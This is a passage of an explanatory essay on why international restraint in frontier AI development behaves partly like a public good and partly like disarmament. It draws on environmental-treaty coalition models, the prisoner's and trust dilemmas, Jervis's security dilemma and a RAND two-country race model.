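# Military and economic advantage, and why restraint in AI is not a pure public good

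## Public goods, self-enforcing treaties and the security dilemma

AI restraint is a state's choice to slow, cap or pause the development of the most capable artificial intelligence systems. The usual case for it is safety. If such systems slipped out of human control, the damage would cross borders, so every other state gains something when one holds back. In this respect restraint resembles cutting greenhouse gas emissions, which each government would rather leave to others. But advanced AI is also a source of military and economic strength. This makes restraint look more like disarmament, because a state that holds back alone may end up weaker than rivals that carry on.

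Economists have studied since around 1990 how many states will join an environmental treaty and stay in it. Political scientists have studied for longer why states that would all prefer fewer weapons keep building them. Their models lead them to different expectations about what makes an agreement last, so it matters which model fits AI.

### What restraint would consist of, and what it costs

A restraint agreement would mostly regulate things that inspectors can count. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, centres on training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. Members would ban training runs above a ceiling. Runs between 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP and the ceiling would need the coalition's approval and monitoring; smaller runs would need neither. Members would also restrict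 research into AI algorithms, since progress there could undo a limit on compute. They would track new AI chips, which is feasible because the supply chain is concentrated, and inspectors would try to determine whether chips were running existing models or training new ones.

A state that accepted limits on AI would lose some benefits whatever its rivals did, and others only if a rival did not accept the limits too. A bakery that closes on Sundays faces the same two kinds of loss. It loses the Sunday sales that customers don't make up on other days, even if the other bakery on the street also closes. If the other bakery stays open, some regulars will shop there on Sundays, and some of them will keep doing so during the week.

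For a state, the missing Sunday sales correspond to the *effort cost* of restraint, which is the products and growth it gives up whatever its rivals do. The departed regulars correspond to the *positional cost*, which is the standing it loses relative to rivals that do not restrain themselves. The standard models of environmental treaties and the worked example below include only an effort cost.

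### Public goods and free riding

Economists call something a pure public good when nobody can keep others from enjoying it and one user's enjoyment leaves no less for the rest. The ozone layer comes close. It shields countries whether or not they have banned ozone-destroying chemicals, and one country's protection does not reduce another's. Countries can therefore free ride, which means enjoying a public good while leaving others to provide it. *International Cooperation to Resolve International Pollution Problems* (Finus, 2004) distinguishes two ways a state can do this. It can stay out of a treaty, or it can sign and then break the terms. Either way, it benefits from what its neighbours do without doing its share.

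A simple example shows how strong the temptation is. Suppose there are ten identical states, and each state that exercises restraint gives up 2.5 and provides a benefit of 1 to every state, including itself. (This assumes that the benefits add up, which is only one way separate efforts can combine.) Exercising restraint therefore leaves a state 1.5 worse off, however many others do the same. If each state looks after only itself, none exercises restraint and all end up with 0. If all ten exercised restraint, each would get 10 − 2.5 = 7.5.

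### Why the treaty has to enforce itself

Ten firms in this position could sign a contract and rely on a court to enforce it, but states have no such court. Barrett (1999) points out in *International Cooperation and the International Commons* that no state has to sign a treaty, and nobody can reliably force a state that has signed to do what it promised. Canada joined the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, but found its obligations costly and withdrew in 2011 (Harstad, *On International Cooperation*, 2024).

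A treaty that lasts must therefore be self-enforcing, meaning that each state, whether inside or outside the treaty, serves its own interest by staying where it is. Economists split this into two tests taken from research on price-fixing cartels. A coalition is *internally stable* if no member gains by leaving and *externally stable* if no outsider gains by joining. A *stable coalition* passes both. Much depends on an assumption behind these tests, which Finus (2008) spells out in *Game Theoretic Research on the Design of International Environmental Agreements*, that when one state leaves, the others stay members and adjust their efforts to whatever now suits them best.

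Now let the ten states form a coalition whose members act for their joint benefit, while the outsiders do as they please.

| Members | Each member gets | Each outsider gets | A member who left would get |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 (restraint does not pay) | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 3 | 0 |
| 4 | 1.5 | 4 | 3 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 5 | 4 |
| 10 | 7.5 | – | 9 |

With two members, each would get 2 − 2.5 = −0.5 from restraint, so neither restrains. With three, each gets 3 − 2.5 = 0.5, and restraint becomes worthwhile. None of the three gains by leaving, because the other two would then stop restraining and the payoff of the state that left would fall from 0.5 to 0. An outsider stays out because it gets 3 without restraining and would get only 1.5 as a fourth member.

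With four members the position is different, because a state that leaves knows the other three will carry on without it, and it goes from 1.5 to 3. The same reasoning unpicks every larger coalition, including the coalition of all ten, where a single deserter would get 9 instead of 7.5. So three is the stable size. The ten states together then get 22.5, against the 75 they could have had, and each free rider does six times as well as each member. (No treaty at all is also stable, since one state that declares itself a member when nobody else has joined changes nothing.)

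Kolstad (2014), in *International Environmental Agreements among Heterogeneous Countries with Social Preferences*, gives the general rule for this linear case. The size of the stable coalition is the cost of acting divided by the benefit that the acting state itself receives, rounded up. Here the ratio is 2.5, so the coalition has three members. Members of the model's coalition stay without any threat of punishment because it is the smallest coalition for which acting makes sense, and any departure would make it collapse.

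Under this rule, large coalitions form when there is little to gain from cooperating. If the cost rises from 2.5 to 8.5, the stable coalition grows to nine of the ten states, but each member gains only 0.5, and even full cooperation would bring each state just 1.5. When cooperation would achieve most, a few states can make it worthwhile among themselves, and the rest have no reason to join them.

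### How general the pessimism is

The ten-state example is simple, but early studies using richer models reached much the same conclusion. *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (Barrett, 1994) presents two models. The first jointly determines how many states sign, what the treaty requires and how non-signatories act. The second is an infinitely repeated game in which states can punish defectors, but only with punishments they would not prefer to negotiate away when the time came. In both models, an agreement improves little on no agreement when many countries share the resource.

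Carraro and Siniscalco (1993), in *Strategies for the International Protection of the Environment*, found that stable coalitions exist but tend to include only a fraction of the negotiating countries. In the earlier discussion-paper version, they wrote "only a small number of countries". In their analysis, members can use the gains from a larger coalition to pay outsiders to join, and such payments can even lead all countries to cooperate. But expanding the coalition in this way requires some form of commitment, which sovereign states have trouble making.

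Later surveys mostly confirm this result. Finus (2004), in *Modesty Pays*, reports that under many specific assumptions about costs and damages, the stable coalition is small and does only marginally better than no cooperation. Harstad works through a case where each state chooses *how much* to cut and costs rise with the square of the cut. No coalition of more than three states is stable, whatever the size of the costs and benefits. It is a coincidence that the limit is again three. Each member of a bigger coalition has to cut more, and the cost of doing so grows faster than the loss from leaving. In suitable units, a member of a four-state coalition nets 4.5 and would get 6 by leaving, while a member of a three-state coalition gets 2 whether it stays or leaves.

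Real treaties have far more members than this, a mismatch economists call the "paradox of international agreements". Part of the explanation is that membership is a poor measure of effort. Finus, writing in 2004, counted 186 parties to the framework convention on climate change, which contained no specific obligations to cut emissions, but only 38 states that had originally accepted emission ceilings under Kyoto. The United States then pulled out of Kyoto. The Montreal Protocol on ozone-destroying chemicals grew from 26 signatories in 1987 to 181 members, but the few studies Finus found suggested that several well-known treaties, including the original Montreal text, required cuts close to what countries would have made anyway.

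The small number also depends on assumptions that not everyone accepts. Tulkens (1997), in *Co-operation vs. Free Riding in International Environmental Affairs*, set the thesis of "small stable coalitions" against a rival thesis of a "grand stable coalition" of all the countries concerned. The disagreement is largely about what the other countries do when one leaves. In one version of the rival approach, a departure makes the remaining states stop cooperating altogether. In the ten-state example, a state that left full cooperation would then see its payoff fall from 7.5 to 0, so none would leave. But the threat may not be credible, because the nine remaining states could still earn 6.5 each by continuing to cooperate and would have to give that up to carry it out. Finus adds that a theory in which everyone cooperates cannot do much to explain why states so often fail to do so in practice.

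A state that looks several moves ahead may see that its own departure would set off others. In Harstad's example, a coalition of four shrinks to three. A member of a coalition of five therefore stays, because it can foresee that if it left, one of the remaining four would leave too. Coalitions of 8, 13 and 20 hold for the same reason. *Stable Coalitions* compares many combinations of rules about who may join, who moves first and what each player expects of the others, and finds outcomes ranging from a few signatories to full cooperation. Small coalitions are thus the usual result when departures go unpunished and nobody looks far ahead, but they aren't inevitable.

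### The prisoner's dilemma and the trust dilemma

Each state in the ten-state example faces a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by defecting whatever the other does, though both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. The table shows a two-player version, with State A's payoff first in each cell. "Races" means developing AI without restraint.

| | B restrains | B races |
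|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 5, 5 | 1, 7 |
| **A races** | 7, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B restrains, A gets 7 by racing and 5 by restraining. If B races, A gets 2 by racing and 1 by restraining. B faces the same payoffs, so both race and get 2 each. These payoffs come from a laboratory experiment by Charness and colleagues, described by Kolstad, that had nothing to do with AI. The players cooperated more than the theory predicts: 45% of the time with these payoffs, 15% when mutual cooperation gave each player 4, and 70% when it gave each 6. Governments may not behave like people in a laboratory, and Kolstad extends such findings to countries only "at some risk".

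Change one number, the prize for racing while the other side restrains, from 7 to 4, and the game is a different one.

| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 5, 5 | 1, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

This is a trust dilemma, also called a stag hunt or assurance game, in which each side prefers to cooperate if the other does and to defect if it does not. The name "stag hunt" comes from Rousseau's hunters, who all eat well if they trap a stag together but fail to catch it if one of them leaves to chase a rabbit. Neither side wants to exploit the other, and A races only out of fear that B will. If A puts the chance that B restrains at *p*, restraining brings A 5*p* + 1(1 − *p*) on average and racing brings 4*p* + 2(1 − *p*), so restraint is better on average when *p* exceeds one half. If restraining alone is a disaster that brings A −5 instead of 1, *p* has to exceed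 seven eighths. Both sides still prefer mutual restraint, but they need far more confidence in each other to reach it.

The distinction matters for treaties because a trust dilemma is much easier to solve: the parties need reassurance about each other, which a good treaty can provide. Some problems can even change from one game to the other. *Earth stewardship* gives the example of the Montreal Protocol, whose threat to restrict trade with non-members made joining attractive to a state once enough others had joined.

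A known catastrophe can have a similar effect. Barrett (2013), in *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes*, discusses an experiment by Milinski and colleagues in which six players each received €40 and together had to put at least €120 into a common pot over ten rounds. If they fell short, each had a 90% chance of losing whatever money they had left. Five of the ten groups failed, which Barrett attributes to a rule against talking. If the players could write a treaty in which everyone pays €20, it would hold. Were one player to drop out, the other five would do best to cut their total to €84, and the player who left would have to either pay the remaining €36 alone or accept the 90% risk of losing everything. Either way, that player could expect to keep about €4, compared with €20 inside the treaty.

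This works because everyone knows where the threshold lies. Barrett found that when players are unsure of it, a little more effort shifts the odds of crossing it only a little, and the ordinary free-rider problem returns. Certainty about the threshold is hard to achieve for AI, where the capability level at which control would fail is largely guesswork.

### The security dilemma

In the ten-state example, a state that refuses to restrain itself withholds a benefit from the others but becomes no better able to hurt them. A state that refuses to limit its weapons does become better able to hurt them. *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis 1978) is the classic treatment of the resulting security dilemma, in which steps that one state takes to be safer make others less safe, so they respond in kind. A householder can put bars on the windows without threatening anyone, but states seldom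 have such options. Britain needed a navy large enough to keep its shipping lanes open, but a navy of that size could also raid any coast and cut off anyone's trade, whatever the British intended.

Jervis argues that the fear of being exploited drives the security dilemma most strongly. In the tables above, being exploited corresponds to the payoff for restraining while the other side races. A state that could withstand being cheated can wait to see what the other does, while one that could not must act on the first ambiguous sign. Americans debating a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb were in effect disagreeing about the size of a positional cost. Opponents thought that their country's margin of safety was wide enough to survive a Soviet lead, while supporters thought that a Soviet lead would make catastrophe all but certain.

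Jervis names two conditions that govern how severe the security dilemma is. The first is whether attack has the advantage over defence, meaning that it is easier to destroy the other side's army and take its territory than to protect one's own. This includes whether a state must spend more or less than a dollar on defence to offset each dollar its rival spends on attack, and whether there is an advantage in striking first. The second condition is whether outsiders can tell the means of attack from the means of defence. For AI, the corresponding questions would be whether a state that had fallen behind could still protect itself, and whether its rivals could tell a model meant for guarding networks from one meant for breaking into them. Combining the two conditions gives four possible worlds.

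| | Attack has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| **Attack and defence look alike** | Doubly dangerous: the only way to be safe is to threaten others | Security dilemma, but states may still be able to feel safe together |
| **Attack and defence look different** | No security dilemma, but aggression is possible; preparations give warning | Doubly stable |

An advantage for defence only eases the security dilemma, because one side's arms still make the other feel less secure, though by less than they make their owner feel more secure. A visible difference between offensive and defensive weapons almost removes the dilemma. Peaceful states can then recognise one another by what they build, see an aggressor preparing, and agree to ban weapons that serve mainly for attack.

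Diplomats between the world wars doubted that anyone could distinguish offensive weapons from defensive ones, and Jervis concedes that no simple definition separates them. Still, some defenses, such as fortresses, cannot be used to invade another country. And in 1922 Japan accepted a navy three-fifths the size of the American one, while the United States agreed not to fortify its Pacific islands. This agreement left each side better able to defend itself than to attack the other.

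Jervis counts nuclear weapons among the technologies that favour defence. Nobody can defend against them, but an attacker can expect destruction in return. Missiles on submarines come closest to the doubly stable world. One side's submarine missiles are little use for destroying the other's, so neither side has a military reason to match what the other builds. Land-based missiles can destroy each other in their silos, so each side is under pressure to keep up with the other.

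Governments act on their beliefs about offence and defence, which can be badly wrong. Before 1914, European leaders took Bismarck's short, easy victories as a guide to the next war. They thought attack had a great advantage, so they raced to arm and then to mobilise, but trenches and machine guns overwhelmingly favoured the defender. Jervis suggests that if they had understood the weapons they already owned, they would have been in the doubly stable world, and even Germany, with strong enemies on two sides, could have made itself secure behind good defences.

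## The view that AI restraint is a public good

States build weapons to threaten others, but an AI system that escaped human control would also threaten the country that built it. On the public-goods view, this shared danger matters most for a treaty, because every government wants to avoid the same disaster and they disagree only over who should bear the burden of preventing it.

### Why nobody could keep the benefit to themselves

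The case for treating AI restraint as a public good is that harm from AI can cross borders. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli et al., 2026) points out that misuse or a malfunction in one place can do damage anywhere. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, are a clear example. Once a developer releases one, nobody can recall the copies, and users can remove the safeguards fairly easily. On this view, a state that prevented a dangerous release would provide a pure public good, like the ozone layer, because it would protect people in every country, including those whose governments had done nothing.

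The argument is strongest for the worst outcomes. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) applies it to AI with general intelligence at or above human level, and explicitly assumes that such systems, if built without adequate safety measures, would pose existential risks that no state could escape. Smaller failures may stay local, since a faulty system that blacks out one city mostly harms that city.

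If the danger from AI is shared, we should expect free riding. Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues make this argument in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, which the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative published in 2025. They expect companies and governments to spend too little on safety. The public-goods view has support in both China and the West. Blomquist and colleagues cite a September 2024 meeting in Venice where Chinese and Western scientists called for governments to recognise AI safety as a global public good. A Chinese report released in Shanghai that July had almost the same phrase as its title.

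### Barrett's five kinds of global public good

Some public goods are much easier to supply than others. A lot depends on what economists call the aggregation technology, the rule by which separate contributions combine into the total supply. Barrett (2007) sorted global public goods into five kinds in *Why Cooperate?*.

| Kind | Supply depends on | Example | Who has to take part | Is enforcement hard? |
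|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single best effort | The largest single effort | Deflecting an asteroid | One state or a small group | Not normally |
| Weakest link | The smallest effort | Eradicating a disease | Every state, up to a minimum standard | Yes, unless states only need to coordinate |
| Aggregate effort | The total of all efforts | Slowing climate change | Enough states to make up the total | Yes |
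| Mutual restraint | States not doing something | Not using nuclear weapons | Every state able to do it | Yes |
| Coordination | States doing the same thing | Standards for oil tankers | Enough states to pass a threshold | No |

If a public good needs only a single best effort, somebody will probably supply it when the state that values it most would gain more than the whole cost, as Barrett wrote in a chapter of the International Task Force on Global Public Goods' *Cross-Cutting Issues* (2006). The United States gained enough from polio vaccines to justify developing them for itself, and the rest of the world uses them too. If no single state gains enough, several can pool their money, as European governments did to found the physics laboratory CERN.

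Smallpox eradication was a weakest-link good. The disease had to disappear from every country, because one remaining outbreak could have reinfected the rest. Eradication cost about $100 million in international assistance and saved the world about $1.35 billion a year. Even so, it only narrowly succeeded, and donors gave little beyond what the World Health Organization required of them. It helped that each country's incentive to eliminate the disease grew as others finished. The last country with smallpox had the strongest incentive, because it could end the disease for good and stop paying for vaccination.

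Coordination is even easier, because nobody gains by acting differently from everyone else. Sweden switched to driving on the right in 1967 to match its neighbours, without needing a treaty to compel it.

### Two attempts to place AI in the scheme

In a 2016 blog post, AI Impacts, a research group that studies the long-run effects of AI, applied Barrett's scheme to superintelligence (AI that far surpasses human abilities). The post covered a future in which governments rather than companies lead development, and it divided the problem into two parts.

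The technical part is giving such a system the right values and keeping it under control. AI Impacts classed this as a "single best effort" problem, like asteroid defence. A solution found anywhere would serve everyone, so some governments would probably pay for the research out of self-interest.

The political part is that leaders who won control of a superintelligence might keep its benefits for their own country or allies. Preventing this is a case of mutual restraint, since every government in that position would have to refrain. This restraint concerns how states use superintelligence. Slowing its development is a different act, but it is also mutual restraint because states would be holding back from something they could do.

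Blomquist and colleagues use three of the five classes. They treat shared standards for assessing safety as an aggregate effort, partly because developers could move to countries with looser rules. They treat basic safety capabilities and monitoring as a weakest link, since unsafe development anywhere could endanger everyone. Breakthroughs such as formal verification, which uses mathematical proof to check that a system behaves as specified, are a single best effort. All of these require states to do something. The paper does not apply mutual restraint, the class for things states agree not to do, so it is of little help in analyzing a treaty that caps development.

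### Safety knowledge and restraint

Much of what people call AI safety is knowledge, such as how to test a model for dangerous abilities. This knowledge is close to a pure public good. Bengio and colleagues argue that states and companies can often share it while losing little or no competitive advantage, much as Boeing and Airbus share information about aviation safety while competing for the same customers. They make an exception for sensitive intellectual property.

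Blomquist and colleagues see a larger exception in safety work that also makes AI more powerful. Research into what happens inside a model can help people supervise it and also help them build a stronger one, and a more reliable system is usually more useful. A government may hold back a safety method because it would help a rival. Other safety work is easy to separate from work that makes AI more powerful, including incident-response plans, shutdown mechanisms and tools that detect harmful content.

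Even so, knowledge is much easier to supply than restraint, because a state can publish a testing method and keep both the method and all of its models, whereas stopping a training run means giving something up. One discovery can also serve the whole world, but one state's restraint does not stop anyone else's project. But knowledge cannot simply replace restraint. Bengio and colleagues report that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents if developers had used them.

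### Does each state's restraint count, or only the last one's?

If ten states are running dangerous projects and one of them stops, there is one less chance of disaster, so restraint looks like an aggregate effort. But if any one project could ruin everybody, nobody is safe until the last one stops, and restraint looks more like a weakest link. The more dangerous each project is, the better the weakest-link description fits.

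Suppose that each of the ten projects has the same independent chance of causing a global catastrophe. Stopping costs a state 2% of what it would lose in the catastrophe, so it pays a state to stop if this lowers the risk by more than two percentage points. (For now, leave out any advantage over rivals.)

| Risk from each project | Risk from all ten | First state to stop cuts the risk by | Last state to stop cuts the risk by | Predicted result |
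|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.6% | 0.9 points | 1 point | Three states stop and seven free-ride |
| 5% | 40% | 3.2 points | 5 points | All ten stop without a treaty |
| 50% | 99.9% | 0.1 points | 50 points | Either nobody stops or all ten do |

At 1%, restraint works almost exactly like an aggregate effort. No state gains enough by stopping alone, and two stopping together would cut the risk by only 1.8 points. Three would cut it by 2.8, enough to outweigh what each gives up. A fourth state would rather benefit from that reduction without stopping itself, so the coalition stays small, as in the standard treaty models.

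At a 5% risk, a government does better by stopping, whatever the others do. Blomquist and colleagues use the economist Mancur Olson's term "privileged group" for actors who gain enough from a public good to supply it regardless of what others contribute. The prospect of extinction would make such a group more plausible for AI than for climate change, because a government that averted extinction would save its entire population. Yet the governments of states with frontier AI have let development continue. Perhaps they think the risk is lower or that they would lose more by stopping than the table assumes, or perhaps they care about something it leaves out.

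If each of ten states has a 50% chance of causing the catastrophe, restraint works like a weakest-link good. The first state to stop achieves almost nothing, because the other nine will very probably cause the catastrophe anyway. But if five states stopped together, the next to stop would cut the risk by 3.1 percentage points, and each further stop would make the next more worthwhile. A treaty would need to get five states to stop at once, but after that it would need no punishments.

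Caparrós and Finus (2016) analyzed the general weakest-link case in *Public good agreements under the weakest-link technology*. In their model, the supply of the good equals the smallest contribution, so a state gains nothing by contributing more than the others. If all states are identical, a coalition of any size is stable, including one of all states, and they need no treaty. This result assumes that states settle on the best of many possible equilibria. Everyone contributing nothing is also an equilibrium, just as ten states racing is in the 50% case.

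Real states differ in how much restraint they want, and under the weakest-link rule the one that wants the least sets the level for everyone. A coalition can raise that level only by including the reluctant state, which would be better off outside. Caparrós and Finus find that without payments between members, no coalition that improves on the starting point is stable. With payments, at least one such coalition is always stable, and sometimes even the coalition of all states is. Much therefore depends on whether the keen members will pay the reluctant ones.

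With AI, the reluctant state might be one whose government doubts the danger. Anomaly (2009) raised a related objection in a review of Barrett's book. He argued that the public-goods framework is appealing because it deals with outcomes that everyone can recognise as beneficial, whatever their moral views. He thought Barrett stretched it too far by applying it to bans on therapeutic cloning and genetic enhancement, whose dangers people dispute. A cap on AI looks more like those bans than like protecting the ozone layer, because governments can accept that an AI catastrophe would be terrible for everyone and still disagree about whether a given training run makes one more likely.

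In a case between the two rules, the danger drops sharply once a certain number of states slow down. As with a climate catastrophe, a treaty then works much better if everyone knows where the threshold lies. In a seminar described by the Stockholm Resilience Centre (2012), Barrett explained that when the threshold is uncertain, states may propose a weaker collective target than the one they know is best, pledge less than even that weaker target requires, and then do less than they pledged.

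### Builders and users of frontier AI

Only states with AI development to hold back can join these coalitions as restrainers. Blomquist and colleagues stress the gap between the few states that build frontier AI and the many that mainly use systems built elsewhere. This gap helps the public-goods view, because a coalition of three looks weak among ten capable states but would include every capable state if only three could build frontier AI. In the 1% case it would also be stable, since two states would not find it worthwhile to stop without the third.

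The states that only use AI would benefit from restraint without being able to supply it. They could pay the builders to show restraint, or refuse to host developers looking for looser rules. But they might not want to. Blomquist and colleagues note that developing countries may fear losing access to AI, or being slower to benefit from it, much as they feared in climate talks that limits on emissions would hold back their industries. Those talks produced the principle of "common but differentiated responsibilities". Blomquist and colleagues also warn that calling safety everyone's responsibility could take pressure off the leading developers and states, which have the most power to provide it.

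### What the nuclear examples give away

Most of the examples of mutual restraint that AI Impacts reproduces from Barrett's book are nuclear: not using nuclear weapons, not spreading them and not testing them. In his 2006 chapter, Barrett had used "mutual restraint" for the ban on ozone-destroying chemicals. Unlike giving up those chemicals, giving up nuclear weapons can leave a country vulnerable to a hostile neighbour that keeps them.

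AI Impacts expected superintelligence to resemble the nuclear case. Other countries would probably see any state developing it as a serious security threat, and fear that the winner would gain a large strategic advantage could start a race in which states put speed before safety. More hopefully, the post forecast that governments would make a substantial attempt to solve the problem through technical research, but this forecast applied only if there was no race. As a remedy, the post suggested that if all the states seeking superintelligence understood the danger equally well, they might develop a taboo like the one that has helped prevent any use of nuclear weapons since 1945, perhaps supported by a treaty among the states able to build superintelligence.

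Blomquist and colleagues run into the same difficulty when they write that states may hesitate to invest in safety if they fear that competitors will invest in offensive AI or economic advantage instead. Such states would hesitate partly because they fear falling behind, a fear that ordinary free riding does not involve. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) makes this distinction between races, in which competition directly undermines safety, and failures to cooperate on measures that would benefit everyone.

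De Neufville and Baum (2021) explain in *Collective Action on Artificial Intelligence* that collective action on AI depends partly on whether the goods at stake are excludable or rivalrous. A pure public good is neither, and safety from a global catastrophe fits that definition. A lead in AI is both excludable and rivalrous, since a state can keep it from others and can only be ahead if someone else is behind. A state that slows down may therefore supply a public good while giving up a private one, and none of the coalition sizes above takes this loss of position into account.

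This matters most for the last state to stop. The last country with smallpox gained nothing by keeping the disease, but the last state developing frontier AI would have no competitors. If each project carried a 1% risk, that state would have to give up its monopoly to reduce the danger by only one percentage point.

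## The view that restraint gives up strategic position

On this view, a government that holds back its AI development makes everyone a little safer but loses ground to its rivals. The shared safety benefit and the government's own loss are *joint products*, the economists' term for outputs that come from a single activity, as wool and mutton both come from sheep.

The argument starts from the claim that more capable AI makes a state more powerful. Power is relative, so a state that pauses while its rivals continue loses power to them, even if its own systems work as well as before. A government that foresees this will hold back only if it expects its rivals to do the same, and it will want good evidence that they will before it stops, since it may never catch up.

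Restraint in climate policy gives up much less strategic position. A country that keeps burning coal while its neighbours pay for wind farms saves money and may attract a few factories with cheap energy, but it can't use its coal plants to dictate terms to other countries. A country that kept training more capable AI while its neighbours paused might be able to use that AI to dictate terms to them.

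### What a rival gains from a pause

A *rivalry utility* puts this into numbers. It equals a state's own AI capability minus its rival's capability times a weight, which measures how much the state minds the rival getting stronger. Suppose States A and B each have a capability of 10 and a weight of 0.5, so that each has a utility of 10 − (0.5 × 10) = 5. A year of unrestricted development adds 4 to a state's capability. If A pauses for that year and B does not, A's capability stays at 10 while B's rises to 14, so A's utility falls to 10 − (0.5 × 14) = 3.

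Now suppose that each state's pause also gives both states a safety benefit of 1.5. After a year, the payoffs (A's first) are as follows.

| | B pauses | B advances |
|---|---|---|
| **A pauses** | 8, 8 | 4.5, 10.5 |
| **A advances** | 10.5, 4.5 | 7, 7 |

The two states face a prisoner's dilemma. A state that pauses loses 4 in capability and gains only 1.5 in safety, so each does better by advancing, whatever the other does. Yet both would prefer that they both pause, because each would then get 8 instead of the 7 it gets when both advance.

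When A pauses alone, B gets 10.5 instead of the 7 it would get if both advanced. Greater safety accounts for 1.5 of the extra 3.5, the kind of benefit a free rider gets from any public good. The other 2 comes from A having fallen behind.

The example also separates the two costs of restraint. Leaving safety aside, a state gets 7 if both advance, 5 if both pause and 3 if it pauses alone. The drop from 7 to 5 is the effort cost, and the further drop from 5 to 3 is the positional cost. With a weight of 1, the whole cost would be positional, so a state would lose nothing in a joint pause but would still lose 4 by pausing alone.

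The strength of this concern depends on who the rival is. American officials worry far more about Chinese AI than about British AI, whereas a tonne of carbon dioxide does the same damage whoever emits it. The value of adding another state to an AI agreement may therefore depend on how much the existing members fear that state.

Companies face a similar temptation. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) argues that a firm can profit from putting AI agents to work without checking their output, while the rest of the economy shares the risk. The paper calls for liability rules that make such firms pay, so that reckless companies do not outcompete careful ones, but no court could impose such rules on states.

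### How AI could turn into power

The first country to make a decisive advance in AI might gain military advantage, new markets, influence over technical standards and wider geopolitical leverage, according to *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025). The three work at RAND, an American policy research organisation.

A rival's gain is most directly a state's own loss when the gain is in military power. Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, made this case in November 2026 when he said that American labs had to keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers were using to break into computer systems (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). How much a state would suffer from falling behind depends partly on Jervis's question of whether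 attack or defence has the advantage.

Economic competition is gentler than military competition because a country that loses the race can still buy the winner's products. Growth still matters for power, since it pays for armies, and revenue from current models pays for the chips that will train future ones. China's president, Xi Jinping, called AI and the digital economy "the engines of innovation-driven growth" at the November 2026 summit of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) forum, according to Prokerala's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026). A state that slowed its AI industry while its rivals did not could keep falling behind for years afterwards.

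Bargaining power comes from controlling something that others need. The United States already uses advanced chips this way. Bessent said that the best chip China could buy, under licence, was Nvidia's second-tier H200. But using this leverage can weaken it. He also said Chinese companies had ordered few H200s because they were trying to build their own chips, though he thought they were many years behind. If access to the best AI models became as important as access to chips, the leading country could decide who got it and on what terms. It would also have strong influence over any AI treaty, so even a government that expects to sign one has a reason to get ahead first.

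### RAND's two-country race

Abraham and colleagues modeled this reasoning as a game about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI that can substitute for human thinking on most or all economic and military tasks. Two identical countries each choose once, without knowing the other's choice, between a baseline pace and an accelerated one that puts less effort into reducing risk. Exactly one of them will develop AGI. Restraint in this game means keeping to the baseline pace, not stopping development.

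The country that wins the race receives a payoff of *A*. The other can still use the technology, so it receives *B*. If both choose the same pace, each has a 50% chance of winning. If only one accelerates, the cautious country's chance falls to *x*, which is below 50%. If either accelerates, both lose *c*, which represents dangers such as loss of control, misuse to build weapons of mass destruction, and war between great powers.

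Suppose the rival is cautious. A country that is also cautious can expect 0.5*A* + 0.5*B*. If it accelerates, it can expect (1 − *x*)*A* + *xB* − *c*. Subtracting one from the other shows that accelerating pays when

(0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) > *c*.

Here *A* − *B* is the difference in value between winning and losing, and 0.5 − *x* is how much haste adds to the chance of winning. Their product is the expected gain from racing a cautious rival, and *c* is the loss from racing.

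If the rival is racing, caution brings *xA* + (1 − *x*)*B* − *c*, and racing brings 0.5*A* + 0.5*B* − *c*. Racing is better by (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*), the same amount as before, but *c* now cancels out because the rival's racing imposes it on both countries either way. So in this game a country never does best by being the only cautious one, however great the danger.

Take *A* = 10, *B* = 2 and *x* = 0.3. The gap between winning and losing is 8 and haste adds 0.2 to the chance of winning, so the threshold is 0.2 × 8 = 1.6. If *c* is 1, which is below the threshold, the expected payoffs are:

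| *c* = 1 | Country 2 is cautious | Country 2 accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| **Country 1 is cautious** | 6, 6 | 3.4, 6.6 |
| **Country 1 accelerates** | 6.6, 3.4 | 5, 5 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma, and both countries end up with 5 when they could have had 6. If *c* is 2, the payoffs become:

| *c* = 2 | Country 2 is cautious | Country 2 accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| **Country 1 is cautious** | 6, 6 | 2.4, 5.6 |
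| **Country 1 accelerates** | 5.6, 2.4 | 4, 4 |

The game is now a trust dilemma, which Abraham and colleagues call a coordination game. Each country prefers to be cautious if its rival is cautious, but still prefers to race if its rival is hasty. A country should be cautious only if it thinks the chance that its rival will be cautious is above the threshold divided by *c*, which here is 1.6 ÷ 2, or 80%. The danger, *c*, would have to rise to 3.2 before a 50% chance was enough.

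In both tables, two cautious countries get 6 each, the same as two racing countries would get if racing were harmless. Restraint therefore takes no effort in the tables, and a cautious country risks only its position. The ten-state example included the effort of restraint but not the risk to position. A real pause in AI development would involve both.

Anything that lowers the threshold makes caution easier. If the loser's payoff rose from 2 to 6, perhaps because the winner had promised to share the benefits, the threshold would fall from 1.6 to 0.8, and a danger of 1 would be enough to remove the temptation to race a cautious rival. The threshold would also fall to 0.8 if haste improved the odds less, with *x* at 0.4.

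The results depend heavily on an extreme version of the weakest-link case, in which one hasty country creates the whole danger and a second adds nothing. Abraham and colleagues note that the game would change if two racers were more dangerous than one. For example, if one racer lowers each country's payoff by 1 and two lower it by 3, a country that races against a racer gets 6 − 3 = 3, less than the 3.4 it would get by staying cautious. Each country then wants to race only if the other does not, a game known as chicken, so a government might sensibly hold back alone.

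Abraham and colleagues also give two reasons why racing might not help. A rushed programme could cause minor accidents and a public backlash that slowed it down, and a country in second place might do well by copying the leader. Abraham and colleagues also assume that both governments agree on how large the danger is, which real governments do not.

### When countries can respond to each other

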